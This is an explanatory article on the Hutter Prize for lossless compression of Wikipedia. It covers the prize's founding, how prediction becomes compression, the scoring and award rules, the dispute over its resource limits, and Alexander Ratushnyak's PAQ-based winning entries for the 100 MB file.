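# The Hutter Prize: founding, rules and record history

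## What is the Hutter Prize, and why does it pay for smaller files?

The Hutter Prize awards cash for lossless compression, which means making a file smaller so that a program can restore the original exactly. All entrants compress the same extract from English Wikipedia, and an entrant whose result is at least one percent smaller than the previous record wins money. Marcus Hutter, an artificial intelligence researcher then at the Australian National University, announced the prize on 6 August 2006 and funds it privately.

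Hutter thinks a program can only compress an encyclopedia very well if it picks up much of what the encyclopedia contains, so the prize uses the size of the compressed file as a stand-in for intelligence, which is much harder to measure. "While intelligence is a slippery concept, file sizes are hard numbers," he writes on the prize's official page, *500'000€ Prize for Compressing Human Knowledge*. Saving disk space is at most a side benefit.

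The Hutter Prize's *Pledge Agreement*, a form for would-be donors, gives the original terms. Whoever improved on the record by X percent won X percent of a 50,000 euro fund. The fund was virtual because donors paid the winners directly. Hutter expected the record to improve by about 3 percent a year. He chaired the committee and managed the fund, Matt Mahoney ran the competition, and Jim Bowery checked claims and looked for sponsors.

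The contest grew out of the Large Text Compression Benchmark, a ranking that Mahoney started on 10 May 2006. The benchmark carries no prize money, and *Rules for the Large Text Compression Benchmark* sets no limit on time, memory or disk space. Bowery, who had proposed a "C-Prize" for compression in 2005, suggested Wikipedia as the test data, as Mahoney recounts in *Rationale for a Large Text Compression Benchmark*. Hutter then put up the prize money. Mahoney had already proposed compression in 1999 as a substitute for the Turing test, which a machine passes if a judge exchanging typed messages with it mistakes it for a human. *Text Compression as a Test for Artificial Intelligence* presents the compression ratio on a standard text as an "objective and quantitative alternative".

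Mahoney cut two test files from the Wikipedia dump of 3 March 2006, as he explains in *About the Test Data*. The first 100 million bytes make up enwik8, the prize file until 2020, and the first 1 billion bytes make up enwik9, the prize file since. About three quarters of enwik9 is clean text, and the rest is tables, links and markup. When Baldrson (2006), in *Compress Wikipedia and Win AI Prize*, told readers of the technology site Slashdot about the contest, the program to beat was Mahoney's paq8f, which compressed enwik8 to 18,324,887 bytes. That figure includes the decompressor, the program that restores the original. The decompressor's size counts because otherwise someone could hide the whole text inside it and submit an empty archive.

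### How prediction becomes compression

Suppose a program reads a text symbol by symbol and, before each one, assigns a probability to every symbol that could come next. Arithmetic coding uses those probabilities to encode the text as a short file. The coder starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it into slices, one for each possible first symbol, each as wide as that symbol's probability. It keeps the slice for the symbol that actually occurs, divides that slice in the same way for the second symbol, and continues to the end of the text. The width of the last slice equals the product of the probabilities assigned to the symbols that occurred. The compressed file is a binary fraction inside that slice.

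For example, suppose the alphabet is a, b and c, with probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 at every step, and the message is "ba". The letter b narrows the interval to the slice from 1/2 to 3/4, and the letter a then narrows it to the lower half of that slice, from 1/2 to 5/8. Every binary fraction that begins 0.100 falls in this range, so the three bits 100 identify the message. The letter b takes two bits and the letter a takes one. In general, a symbol with probability p takes log2(1/p) bits, and because the probabilities multiply, the bit counts add. *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* (Mazor, Morgan and Pass, 2026) puts the overhead of the coding at no more than two bits for the entire message, which is negligible in a file of this size.

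To decompress the file, a program runs the same model, computes the same slices and finds the one containing the stored number, which gives the first symbol. It then feeds that symbol to the model to get the next set of slices, and repeats the process for each remaining symbol. The file doesn't need to include the probabilities, because the compressor and decompressor can both compute them.

The programs that win the prize predict single bits. A bit predicted at probability 1/2 takes 1 bit to encode, which saves nothing, while a bit predicted at 15/16 takes 0.093 bits. If a model gives 15/16 to a 0 and a 1 turns up instead, encoding it takes 4 bits. When the model's probabilities are right, this happens only once in sixteen times, and the average is about 0.34 bits. But if the model is overconfident and those same bits are really coin flips, they take about 2 bits each on average, twice as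 many as they would with no prediction.

Hutter Prize entries differ mostly in how well their models predict, and nobody wins by inventing a better coder. Fraser (2026), in the lecture *The Hutter Prize*, calls coding a "solved" problem because existing methods already come extremely close to the theoretical limit.

Predicting an encyclopedia well takes several kinds of knowledge. Hutter illustrates this in the contest's FAQ, *Human Knowledge Compression Contest*, with a short passage from a Wikipedia article on markup languages with twelve words blanked out. A reader who knows no English can only match strings. Because the passage opens by mentioning "HTML and XML documents", HTML and XML are reasonable guesses for two later blanks before the word "documents". A reader who knows English can also work out that the verb after "can be" should be "represented". Another blank is the number of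 types in a list, and a reader who can count will fill in "two" because the list names a numeric reference and a character reference. An expert would also fill in "attribute values" and guess that the first missing word is SGML, an older markup language.

Each of these guesses saves bits. A model that treated 50,000 words as equally likely would need 15.6 bits to encode each one, whereas a model that gave "two" a probability of 0.9 would need only 0.15 bits to encode it. Spelling works the same way on a smaller scale, since the letter r after "characte" takes almost no bits.

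The prize requires exact restoration of the text, even though people remember the gist of what they read rather than the wording. Mahoney's reason is partly practical, since with lossy compression human judges would have to decide whether the restored text was good enough. He also thinks keeping the exact wording adds little to the file size. If there are 1,000 ways to express the same idea in a sentence, recording which one the author picked takes log2(1000), or about 10 bits. Hutter adds that anyone with a good lossy compressor can make it lossless by appending a table of corrections.

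### From compression to intelligence

Hutter informally defines intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. To act well, an agent has to predict the results of its actions, which requires finding regularities in what it has seen so far. Compression also works by finding regularities. Hutter's example is a string of 1,000 digits beginning 14159. Recognising these as the decimals of π lets someone who had seen only noise both shorten the string and predict digit 1,001.

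Ideal compression would reduce a file to its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs it. For enwik9, that program would be the smallest possible self-extracting archive, which contains both the compressed data and its decompressor. No algorithm can compute this length in general, so each new record only sets an upper bound on it.

In 2000 Hutter proved a theorem about a goal-seeking agent in an unknown environment that a computer could simulate. In Mahoney's summary, the agent does best by guessing that the shortest program consistent with its observations so far controls the environment. Mahoney makes a more direct argument for text. A machine that could compute the probability P of any string of human writing could give each possible answer a to a question q the probability P(qa)/P(q), the probability of question and answer together divided by that of the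 question alone. It would then answer as people do and pass the Turing test.

Both arguments concern ideal cases. The theorem is about an agent that no computer can run, and Mahoney's machine has the exact distribution of human language. Neither establishes how much intelligence a 1 percent reduction in file size corresponds to.

Hutter writes that better compression provably means better prediction, but this requires a condition on the compressor. Mazor and colleagues prove an equivalence of this kind for compressors that preserve order, meaning that if one text comes before another alphabetically, so does its compressed version. Any such compressor yields an equally good next-symbol predictor. Without that condition, the equivalence fails if one-way functions exist, as most cryptographers believe. These are functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. For example, a file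 might hold a scrambled key followed by the key itself. A compressor can store just the key, since the scrambled version can be recomputed from it, but a program reading from left to right cannot feasibly guess the key from its scrambled version. This hardly affects the prize in practice, because the winning programs contain an explicit predictor and an arithmetic coder.

### The evidence from language models

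For a long time the argument had little data behind it. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, made a test possible because they predict the next symbol and are also tested on many other tasks. In *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) measured how well 31 public models from different organisations compressed text too recent to have been in their training data. They used about 131 million characters of web pages, 98 million of computer code and 101 million of mathematics papers. They then compared the results with the models' scores on 12 benchmarks of knowledge and common sense, coding, and mathematical reasoning.

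Compression was measured in bits per character, where lower is better, so a link between compression and ability should appear as a negative correlation. The correlation was -0.93 overall and around -0.95 within each of the three areas. A straight line predicted a model's average score with a typical error of about 3 points.

The correlation was much weaker when the text did not match the skill, such as when mathematics scores were compared with the compression of ordinary web pages. The study also left the Qwen models out of the mathematics fit because of signs that they had seen benchmark questions in training. It tested only well-trained models, on short contexts, before the fine-tuning that turns a model into an assistant.

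A follow-up study on programming also linked better compression to higher scores, but the relation was logarithmic rather than linear. In *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?*, Xuyang, Luo and colleagues (2025) tested newer code models on the earlier coding test and found no clear straight-line relation. They built a broader set of tasks in several programming languages, gave every model the same brief training in answer format, and measured compression on code from repositories created between May and November 2024. Bits per character now correlated at -0.956 with the logarithm of the score, and the logarithmic fit had half the error of the linear one. On this curve, each further saving in bits goes with a larger gain in score than the one before. The researchers suspect that the earlier straight line was part of this curve.

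Among language models, better compressors tend to be more capable. This is decent support for using compression as a measure of capability, but weaker support for using it as a target. A model with more parameters and more training data will usually improve at both compression and benchmarks, so the correlation doesn't show whether working on compression alone, by any method, would also improve other capabilities.

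The prize also differs in counting the size of the model, which Huang and colleagues left out because they considered it negligible over a large enough volume of text. A model with 7 billion parameters, even at one byte each, is seven times as big as enwik9. Entrants who want a large model therefore have to let it learn from the file while compressing it. *tufazip* (He, 2026) did this for Mahoney's benchmark with a neural network of 163 million parameters. The decoder repeats the same learning as it restores the text, so *tufazip* had to store only a small starting network of 4.33 MB, and the total came to 105,388,353 bytes.

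Fraser doubts that the winning programs are more "intelligent" in any useful sense. He points out that nobody knows whether their gains come from syntax, meaning or just Wikipedia's formatting, and that modelling meaning may take up more bytes than it saves. Hutter concedes that entrants may tune their programs to the file, but he expects the major progress to come from programs that learn the rules of language from the data, and those would compress other texts well too. Mahoney says it is not known whether his benchmark will lead to AI.

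### From 100 MB to 1 GB

Hutter began with the 100 MB file enwik8, though he admits there were good arguments for starting with the larger enwik9, the natural choice if the goal was to capture human knowledge. He expected interest to peak at the launch and wanted people with ordinary home computers to be able to enter. Many standard compressors crashed or ran extremely slowly on enwik9, while enwik8 was small enough to download over an analog modem. The reason he found most compelling was that clever programs can take a ridiculously long time even on small files, so a bigger file would have excluded some of the smarter ideas.

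On 21 February 2020, Marcus Hutter increased the file size, the prize fund and the limits on time, memory and disk space tenfold. The fund rose to 500,000 euros, or 5,000 euros for each percent of improvement. He could finally afford bigger prizes, and more than 10 GB of memory was standard by then. He also allowed more time because processor speeds had disappointed him. He had scientific reasons too. Language processing had advanced enormously by training on billions of words, and the new file, enwik9, holds roughly as much non-visual information as a typical adult, so human-level compression might be possible only on the larger file. Bowery (2020), in *Hutter Prize Goes Big*, compared the amount of text in enwik9 to what a person can read in a lifetime.

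The usual estimate of how small a human could make the file is 75 MB, based on work by Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory. Around 1950, Shannon had people guess a text one character at a time, and from their guesses he estimated that English carries between 0.6 and 1.3 bits of information per character. At 0.6 bits, a billion characters take up 75 million bytes. Hutter estimates that the prize would pay about 223,000 euros in total if entrants reached that size in steps of 1 percent. As of late October 2026, the record was 100,424,672 bytes, or 0.80 bits per character.

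The 75 MB figure is rough. It is based on the low end of Shannon's range, and Shannon's texts had no capitals, digits, punctuation or Wikipedia markup. Mahoney put the true value for such plain text at about 1 bit per character. At that rate, a file of this length would compress to 125 MB, and compressors had already beaten that on enwik9 before the prize moved to it. When Mahoney last revised his rationale, in 2009, nobody had measured how well people can predict this text.

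## How is an entry measured, and how is the award computed?

An entrant submits a compressor, a program that reads enwik9 and writes a self-extracting archive. The archive must reproduce enwik9 exactly when run with no other input. Under the rules as of June 2026, an entry's total size, S, is the size of the compressor plus the size of the archive. S must be at least 1 percent below the previous record, L.

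*fx2-cmix* (Orav and Knoll, 2024) documents an entry that won in October 2024. Its compressor was 441,463 bytes and its archive 110,351,665 bytes, so the total size, S, was 110,793,128 bytes. The record to beat was 112,578,322 bytes.

According to the sizes in the program's log, the compressor held 140,332 bytes of program, a 100,088-byte compressed dictionary, and a 201,043-byte compressed list of the order in which to process the articles. The archive held the same program and dictionary, and 110,111,245 bytes of compressed text. The program and dictionary therefore counted twice, while the list counted once because the decompressor can restore the articles' original order without it.

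### Why the programs count

Counting the decompressor's size stops entrants from hiding the whole text in it and also accounts for less extreme forms of built-in data. Hutter gives two examples in the Hutter Prize's *Human Knowledge Compression Contest Frequently Asked Questions & Answers*. An older compressor, PAQ8H, came with 800 KB of ready-made tokens, and a language model can have billions of parameters. Either has an advantage over a program that starts from nothing, so this data counts toward the entry's size.

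Counting the decompressor's size could encourage short, unreadable code. Hutter thinks the effect is small because a typical decompressor is under 100 KB, while a 1 percent improvement requires saving about 1 MB. At the rate that applied to fx2-cmix, one euro for every 225 bytes, cutting 10 KB from a program that counts twice would still have earned about 89 euros. Orav and Knoll replaced some of their code with simpler code to keep the executable small.

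In the enwik8 contest, only the sizes of the archive and the decompressor counted. Hutter added the compressor's size for enwik9 in 2020, partly to stop entrants from compressing the file by hand or on hardware that most contestants can't get. A time limit on the compressor wouldn't be enough, because an entrant could spend a year preparing the archive and then submit a "compressor" that ignores enwik9 and outputs a stored copy of the archive. Counting the compressor's size means that this trick roughly doubles S.

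The rule also makes handmade word tables add two to three times as much to an entry's measured size, so a short program that builds the table from enwik9 itself can be the better choice. Hutter also wants the score to cover learning as well as prediction. In his view, the compressor does the learning and the decompressor only predicts.

Entrants may instead submit the compressor, the decompressor and the compressed data as three separate files, but then the decompressor counts twice. This matches the standard arrangement, where the compressor has to contain a copy of the decompressor to write it into the archive. The doubling also stops an entrant from submitting a tiny compressor that writes an empty file and hiding all the compressed text in the decompressor. Without it, S would then be no larger than the decompressor plus the archive, and would exclude the compressor's size. If the compressor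 and decompressor are the same program, the doubling doesn't apply and S includes two copies of that program.

The starting record for enwik9 fits the three-file formula. Mahoney's *Large Text Compression Benchmark* lists the program behind it, phda9, with 116,544,849 bytes of compressed data and a decompressor of 42,944 bytes. Adding three times the decompressor's size to the compressed data gives 116,673,681 bytes, exactly the prize's baseline. The formula yields this sum when the compressor and decompressor are the same size.

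Entrants can submit zipped source code in place of an executable, and the length of any command-line options counts toward S. The programs must run without a network connection or outside files such as dictionaries. They only have to work on enwik9.

### From submission to payment

Along with the files, entrants send a one-line instruction for running them, the file sizes, the approximate running time and memory use, a description of their test machine and an explanation of the ideas behind the program. The judges take entries in the order they arrive. The public then has at least 30 days to comment before Hutter pays an award. If entrants break their own record within 30 days, the earlier entry counts as withdrawn. An entry that misses the 1 percent threshold leaves L unchanged for later entrants.

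Checking an entry is slow. Mahoney (2021), in *Re: HKCP Time*, reported that one version of Knoll's program cmix-hp took more than 52 hours to compress enwik9 on his laptop and another 52 to decompress it. He could compare the result with the original only after both steps had finished.

The decompressor has to compute exactly the same probabilities as the compressor. If another processor rounds one number differently, the rest of the text can come out wrong. *cmix-obias*, an entry from August 2026, relies on processor instructions that return approximate reciprocals, and the results can vary between chips. Its files include a three-second test that checks whether a processor returns the expected values.

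Bowery (2024), in *Guidance for new contestants*, wrote that every winning entry since 2021 had crashed on his AMD Ryzen computer, which he blamed on a compiler bug. In October 2021 he saw a version of cmix-hp crash after 37 hours, with 90 percent of the decompression done. He now recommends that entrants test on a rented Google cloud machine, so that anyone can repeat the run on the same configuration.

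Winners must publish documented source code under a recognised open-source licence before they get paid. Hutter introduced this requirement with the 2020 contest because earlier winning code had remained private. Nazarov (2024), in *Publishing sources should probably be the last requirement*, worried that an entry might fail on the judges' machine for some minor reason, and that a rival could copy the published idea while the entrant was still fixing the fault. Bowery replied that entrants don't have to publish until the judges are satisfied and the comment period begins. He wrote that in a dispute the judges would be "extremely biased toward the original contestant".

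In August 2026, *Semi-automated Judging Assistant* (Bowery 2026) announced a test version of software that does much of this work. It rebuilds the entry from source, runs it in an isolated container, enforces the resource limits, checks the restored file and proposes a score for a human to review. Entries were arriving at 30 times the earlier rate, and running strangers' programs is a security risk. Using the software is not a new requirement, but entries that follow its instructions may get a faster decision. Bowery also hoped to avoid making entrants rent cloud machines, to keep the contest open to people who are "skill-rich but cash-poor".

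Hutter has the final say on whether to recognise a record and how much to pay, and nobody can legally enforce payment. Committee members may set records but can't collect money for them.

### The award formula

The award is

award = Z × (L − S)/L

where Z is the prize fund of 500,000 euros. For fx2-cmix, L − S was 1,785,194 bytes, or 1.586 percent of L. Multiplied by 500,000 euros, this comes to 7,929 euros. The Hutter Prize's official table lists the award as 7,950 euros, which is the result if the gain is first rounded to 1.59 percent.

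After an award, S becomes the new L, so the next entrant after fx2-cmix had to get below 109,685,197 bytes. Z stays at 500,000 euros because it only sets the award for each percent of improvement, and awards are not deducted from it. Someone who halved the record three times in a row would win 250,000 euros each time, or 750,000 in all. The smallest possible award is always 5,000 euros, but the number of bytes an entrant must save to earn it falls as the record gets smaller. At the late October 2026 record, 1 percent is about 1.0 MB and one euro corresponds to 201 bytes.

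Hutter calculates that if the file shrank in steps of 1 percent, the prize would have paid out 500,000 euros by the time the file reached about 43 MB. Each step pays 5,000 euros, so this would take 100 steps. Each step leaves 99 percent of the previous size, so the final size would be the 116.7 MB baseline times 0.99^100 (0.366), or 42.7 MB.

The formula slightly favours splitting an improvement across several entries. Three separate 1 percent improvements earn 15,000 euros, while the same total reduction in one entry earns about 14,850. An entrant who split an improvement this way would gain about 150 euros but risk someone else setting a record between the submissions. Hutter notes that a logarithmic formula, Z × ln(L/S), would remove the difference.

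### Limits on time, memory and hardware

Each program may use at most 10 GB of memory and 100 GB of disk space. It may not use a GPU, the type of chip on which most neural networks run. It must finish in less than 70,000/T hours, where T is the computer's score on Geekbench 5, a standard speed test, so slower computers get more time.

Orav and Knoll tested fx2-cmix on a cloud machine with T = 1,026, which gave a time limit of 70,000/1,026 = 68.2 hours. Decompression took about 65 hours and used up to 9.75 GB of memory, close to the memory limit, but only about 21 GB of disk. On one of the judges' machines, a laptop with T = 1,427, the time limit is 49 hours.

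The 2020 launch text allowed 100 hours, and parts of the Hutter Prize's FAQ still give that figure. By 17 June 2021 Hutter was using a limit of 50,000/T, or 35 hours on the same laptop. Artemiy Margaritov's entry starlit took about 48 hours on that laptop, and Hutter decided to accept it as an exception. Knoll's cmix-hp was only about 10 percent slower than starlit and compressed about 1 percent better, so on 10 July Hutter proposed permanently relaxing the limit to 70,000/T, the figure in the current rules.

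### What unrestricted programs achieve

Mahoney's benchmark has no such limits, so it gives some idea of what they exclude. It also measures size differently, counting the compressed data and the zipped decompressor but not the compressor, so fx2-cmix totals 110,351,665 bytes there and 110,793,128 in the prize.

In March 2026 fx2-cmix ranked third. The second-place program, cmix, had a result of 108,244,767 bytes. Like fx2-cmix, it combines the predictions of many models, but it took 173 hours to compress the file and used 31 GB of memory. The first-place program, nncp, had a result of 107,261,318 bytes. Bellard describes it in *NNCP* as an experiment in practical compression with neural networks. It uses a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. The best result without limits was only 2.8 percent smaller than the best result within them.

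That table is now out of date. On 7 September 2026, *tufazip*, from the research company Tufa Labs, took second place with 105.4 MB. *One gigabyte of Wikipedia losslessly compressed to 105.39MB* (Downing, 2026) reports that *tufazip* needs two Nvidia B200 GPUs and about a week to compress or decompress the file.

Stored at two bytes each, the weights (parameters) of *tufazip*'s full network would take up 326 MB, three times the size of the compressed file. The decompressor can relearn them because the compressor encodes each stretch of text before training on it, so both programs have the same weights when they reach the next stretch. Decompression therefore has to repeat all the training.

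A network that learns this way also predicts poorly at the start, which matters less in a longer file. Mahoney's figures for nncp are consistent with this. Its compressed file was 2 percent larger than cmix's on the 100 MB enwik8, but its total was about 1 percent smaller on the 1 GB enwik9.

*tufazip* stores a small network that was trained in advance with 34 million parameters and reduced to about one bit per parameter. To give the full network a better start, the program copies the small network's two trained layers into the full network's twelve, which then learn independently. The stored weights are worthwhile only if they shrink the compressed text by more than their own 4.33 MB. The prize would count them twice, because the compressor needs a copy too, and *tufazip*'s total would rise to at least 109.7 MB.

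According to Downing, by 21 November a dozen hybrid compressors could beat *tufazip*, and none relied on a neural network alone. The prize record of late October was also about 5 MB smaller than *tufazip*'s result, even though the record's size includes the compressor. The limits rule out *tufazip*'s method, but on this file it hasn't beaten programs that obey them.

### The dispute over the limits

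In *Towards a Better Hutter Prize*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern admires the contest's theory but calls it "marooned on the wrong side of the scaling laws". Scaling laws describe how language models get predictably better at predicting text as developers give them more parameters, data and computing power, all of which the prize restricts. Gwern calculates that a model 1 TB larger than its rival that saves 0.01 bits per byte of text would need about 800 TB of text to make up for its size, so it could not win on enwik9. Gwern adds that in 20 years the prize has had almost no visible influence on mainstream AI, apart from giving researchers two convenient test files.

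Hutter defends the limits partly on grounds of cost. If 10,000 people took part and half of them had to spend 100 euros on more memory, they would together spend 500,000 euros, as much as the nominal fund. More computing power improves compression even when the algorithm stays the same, and he doesn't want to reward whoever can afford the most. He also considered penalizing running time instead of capping it. In theory, the penalty should be one bit for each doubling of the running time. But a program that takes 30 days would then be penalized only 21 bits, or less than 3 bytes, more than one that takes a second.

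Hutter bans GPUs mainly because they favour certain ideas. A GPU is fast when it can apply the same operation to many numbers at once, and methods that don't fit this pattern look worse than they are. Hutter's example is sparse neural networks, in which most of the connections are missing. They seemed superior to dense ones, but GPUs could hardly exploit this until manufacturers added support for it. Bowery (2024), in *Kaido Orav’s fx-cmix Wins 6911€ Hutter Prize Award!*, makes the same argument using Sara Hooker's term "the hardware lottery", which means that existing hardware can determine which research directions look promising. He regards the prize as a contest for science and Mahoney's benchmark as its counterpart for technology.

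These are good reasons for having a contest on ordinary computers, and the 2026 results suggest that the limits still leave room for large gains. But they don't address Gwern's complaint about influence. Hybrid programs may also have beaten *tufazip* more because of the file than because of their methods, since one gigabyte is very little text for a large network to learn from. Hutter suggests that large networks should either learn as they compress or compete on larger collections of text.

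Gwern would stop counting program size in the score. Entrants would train on any public text, and organisers would then use a fixed amount of computing power to test the frozen models on later Wikipedia edits. Each entrant would also receive the current champion's predictions and score only for improving on them.

Hutter objects to ordinary test sets because a model may already have seen the test text, and because entrants could hide it in their programs. Using text written after entries are submitted would avoid both problems, but the organisers would have to run large models on specialised hardware, perhaps every month. The prize's judges have so far used only a few computers of their own and occasionally a rented one.

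## How did one programmer win all four awards for the 100 MB file?

When the contest opened in August 2006, the program to beat was paq8f, a general-purpose compressor that Mahoney had released earlier that year. Over the next eleven years four entries won money, and all four came from Alexander Ratushnyak, whose name the prize site spells Rhatushnyak. The Hutter Prize's official tables give these figures:

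| Program | Date | Decompressor (bytes) | Total size (bytes) | Gain | Award |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| paq8f (baseline) | 24 March 2006 | 35,328 | 18,324,887 | – | – |
| paq8hp5 | 25 September 2006 | 174,616 | 17,073,018 | 6.8% | €3,416 |
| paq8hp12 | 14 May 2007 | 99,696 | 16,481,655 | 3.5% | €1,732 |
| decomp8 | 23 May 2009 | 16,720 | 15,949,688 | 3.2% | €1,614 |
| phda9 | 4 November 2017 | 42,448 | 15,284,944 | 4.17% | €2,085 |

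The total size fell by 16.6 percent, from 1.466 to 1.223 bits per character (the official table lists 1.225), and Ratushnyak won 8,847 euros. Hutter's FAQ gives the reduction as about 14 percent, which doesn't match the sizes in the table.

Ratushnyak had a head start. All his winning programs build on PAQ, a family of open-source compressors that Mahoney began in 2000. *The PAQ Data Compression Programs* lists Ratushnyak among 13 contributors, and one of his versions, paq8h, led Mahoney's enwik9 ranking on the day the prize opened.

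### How context mixing works

PAQ compresses a file one bit at a time, using a method called context mixing. Hundreds of small models each estimate the probability that the next bit is a 1. A mixer combines their estimates into a single probability, which goes to the arithmetic coder.

Each model has its own context, which is the part of the preceding text it uses. One model might use the last three characters, and another the current word so far and the word before it. The model looks up which bits followed the same context earlier in the file and turns that record into a probability for the next bit. Some contexts skip characters, so a model can still match a phrase when one letter differs.

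The mixer first converts each probability p_i to log-odds:

x_i = ln(p_i / (1 − p_i))

It then multiplies each x_i by a weight w_i, adds up the results and converts the sum back to a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−Σ w_i x_i))

Suppose two models estimate the probability that the next bit is a 1 as 0.9 and 0.6, and each model has a weight of 0.5. Their log-odds are 2.197 and 0.405, and the weighted sum is 1.301, which converts back to a probability of 0.786. If the bit is a 1, encoding it takes 0.35 bits. With a plain average of the two probabilities, 0.75, it would take 0.42 bits.

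Log-odds give confident predictions more influence. A model with no evidence either way predicts 0.5, which has log-odds of zero and adds nothing to the sum. The weights don't have to add up to 1, so when models agree, their combined prediction can be more confident than any single one. For example, two predictions of 0.9, each with a weight of 1, combine to 0.988.

After each bit, the mixer corrects the weights:

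w_i ← w_i + η (y − p) x_i

Here y is the actual bit, and η a small constant that sets the speed of learning. In the example, the error y − p is 0.214. With η at 0.1, the first model's weight rises from 0.5 to 0.547 and the second's to 0.509, because the first model gave the correct bit a higher probability. If the bit had been a 0, it would have taken 2.2 bits to encode, and the first model would have lost much more weight than the second. The decompressor makes the same corrections, so the file doesn't need to contain any weights.

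The actual mixer has many sets of weights. Knoll and de Freitas (2011), in *A Machine Learning Perspective on Predictive Coding with PAQ*, worked out the design of paq8l, a close relative of paq8f, largely by reading its source code. Paq8l has 552 models and 3,080 sets of weights. For each bit it selects seven sets based on context, such as the previous character or the length of the longest match with earlier text, so the weights used after a bracket can differ from those used after a letter. Each selected set produces a mixture, and a second mixer combines the seven. Only 3,864 of the 1.7 million weights in the first stage change after each bit, which keeps the program fast enough to use. Finally, a correction table adjusts the result by comparing past predictions with the actual bits, typically reducing the error by about 1 percent.

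On the Calgary corpus, a standard set of 14 test files, paq8l averaged 1.73 bits per character, while one of the best programs using the older method, prediction by partial matching, averaged 2.04. It was unclear why PAQ's mixer worked so well until *Online Learning with Gated Linear Networks (2017)* showed that it belongs to a broader class of networks with provable learning properties. The design is still in use. *The 2026 Algorithmic Information Theory Data Compression Challenge (2026)* describes an entry that combines PAQ's bit-by-bit mixing with networks of this class.

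Improving the mixer made little difference. When Knoll and de Freitas gave its second stage a more elaborate learning rule, the average compressed size of the Calgary files fell by only about 0.1 percent. Ratushnyak gained far more by changing the text that the models work on.

### A dictionary made for one file

Przemysław Skibiński, another PAQ contributor, had written a program that replaces English words with short codes before compression. The decompressor turns the codes back into words. Ratushnyak's paq8h included this step and compressed enwik8 to 17,674,700 bytes, well below paq8f's result. But the program came with a general English dictionary, and together they took up 801,612 bytes even when zipped. That made the total about 18.48 million bytes, larger than the baseline.

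Ratushnyak submitted his first entry, paq8hkcc, on 20 August 2006. A day later he submitted paq8hp1, a version of paq8h with a dictionary made for enwik8. Most of its improvement on paq8h came from the smaller program. The program and its dictionary took up 206,764 bytes, about 600,000 fewer than paq8h's, while the compressed text shrank by only 108,000 bytes.

Four more entries followed within five weeks. Mahoney's program notes describe what changed:

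| Entry | Date in 2006 | Total size (bytes) | Below paq8f | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| paq8hkcc | 20 August | 17,841,823 | 2.6% | First entry |
| paq8hp1 | 21 August | 17,773,533 | 3.0% | Dictionary tuned to enwik8 |
| paq8hp2 | 28 August | 17,595,736 | 4.0% | Commonest words grouped by part of speech, the rest sorted alphabetically |
| paq8hp3 | 3 September | 17,419,748 | 4.9% | Common words grouped by meaning or ending, rarer ones sorted from the last letter backwards |
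| paq8hp4 | 10 September | 17,245,509 | 5.9% | More of the rarer words grouped by meaning |
| paq8hp5 | 25 September | 17,073,018 | 6.8% | 1,280 more words, making 44,880 |

The order of the words matters because it determines their codes. The 80 most common words have one-byte codes, the next 2,560 have two-byte codes and the rest have three-byte codes. Nearby words in the dictionary get similar codes. If the codes for prepositions all start with the same bits, a model can predict those bits confidently wherever a preposition is likely, even if it can't predict which one. It can also apply what it has learned about one preposition to the others.

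Mahoney helped to isolate this effect by using several of the entries only to replace words with codes, then compressing the results with ppmonstr, a program from outside the PAQ family. The dictionaries in paq8hp2 and paq8hp4 contain the same words in different orders. The later order made the compressed text 95,480 bytes smaller, but the dictionary compressed less well once it was no longer alphabetical, which added back 26,400 bytes. The net saving was 69,080 bytes, about a fifth of the difference between the two contest entries. Changes to the models probably account for much of the rest, and PAQ may also make better use of the new codes because it predicts individual bits.

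Grouping words by meaning made the file smaller, but the groups were built into the program's dictionary, not learned from the text. Mahoney had expected the first entrants to tune their programs to the file in this way and called it "low hanging fruit". He thought later progress would depend on programs that learn syntax and meaning for themselves. The tuning also helped with other English text. According to *Data Compression Programs*, a later version of Ratushnyak's program compresses English text better and faster than paq8l, though it does worse on images and other binary data.

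The first award went to paq8hp5. Slashdot's *First Hutter Prize Awarded* (2006) reported that Ratushnyak asked for part of the money to go to Skibiński for his early work on PAQ.

### Two rivals and the memory limit

Two other programmers had submitted entries on 16 August, four days before Ratushnyak. Rudi Cilibrasi's raq8g added a model of nested brackets to paq8f and reached 18,167,215 bytes. The gain was 0.9 percent, below the 1 percent threshold that Cilibrasi believed he had cleared. A few hours later Dmitry Shkarin submitted durilca0.5h, which reached 18,044,703 bytes, a gain of 1.5 percent. It finished in about half an hour, while the PAQ programs took five hours or more, but it used 1,650 MB of memory.

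Goldshteyn (2006), in *Hutter prize entries?*, asked why raq8g and durilca0.5h had disappeared from the prize page. Mahoney replied that the rules were in dispute. The contest now had a 1 GB memory limit, but nobody had stated it when the two entries came in. His own benchmark had asked only for "reasonable" resources, and he had upgraded his computer to 2 GB to test both entries. With 2 GB, raq8g improved on the baseline by 2.0 percent, although Cilibrasi had never claimed such a result. With 1 GB, durilca0.5h improved on it by less than 1 percent.

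One participant in the discussion thought Shkarin deserved the prize because he had beaten the threshold under the rules at the time. Goldshteyn leaned towards Cilibrasi, who had submitted first. Hutter paid neither. The official table lists Shkarin's durilca0.5h as rejected for its memory use and Cilibrasi's raq8g as rejected for missing the 1 percent threshold "and others". Shkarin's entry was arguably rejected under a rule written after he submitted it. Even so, paq8hp1 beat his result within a week using 748 MB of memory.

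Ratushnyak had trouble getting enough memory himself. The Hutter Prize's FAQ quotes a message from a successful contestant who had no access to a computer with 1 GB. The best he had found was a 512 MB machine 7 or 8 km away, about 20 minutes by bicycle, so he mostly tested on a 5 MB piece of enwik8, with a setting that used about 210 MB. The message is unsigned, but elsewhere in the FAQ Hutter says that the first winner had to cycle 8 km to a friend's computer to test his code. Hutter adds that this winner now has a lucrative job in Canada, as an example of how contestants can profit beyond the prize money.

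### From paq8hp6 to phda9

Ratushnyak released seven more versions between October 2006 and May 2007. The last, paq8hp12, won the second award. It saved 591,363 bytes compared with paq8hp5, and about an eighth of that came from a smaller program. From paq8hp9 onwards, the contest versions worked only with the memory setting he used for the prize.

Bowery (2007) writes in *Alexander Ratushnyak Wins Second Hutter Prize Payout* that Ratushnyak had studied data compression since 1991 and had a doctorate. Most of his work on these versions was planning experiments, running them and studying the results. He regarded compression as a science, an art and a sport.

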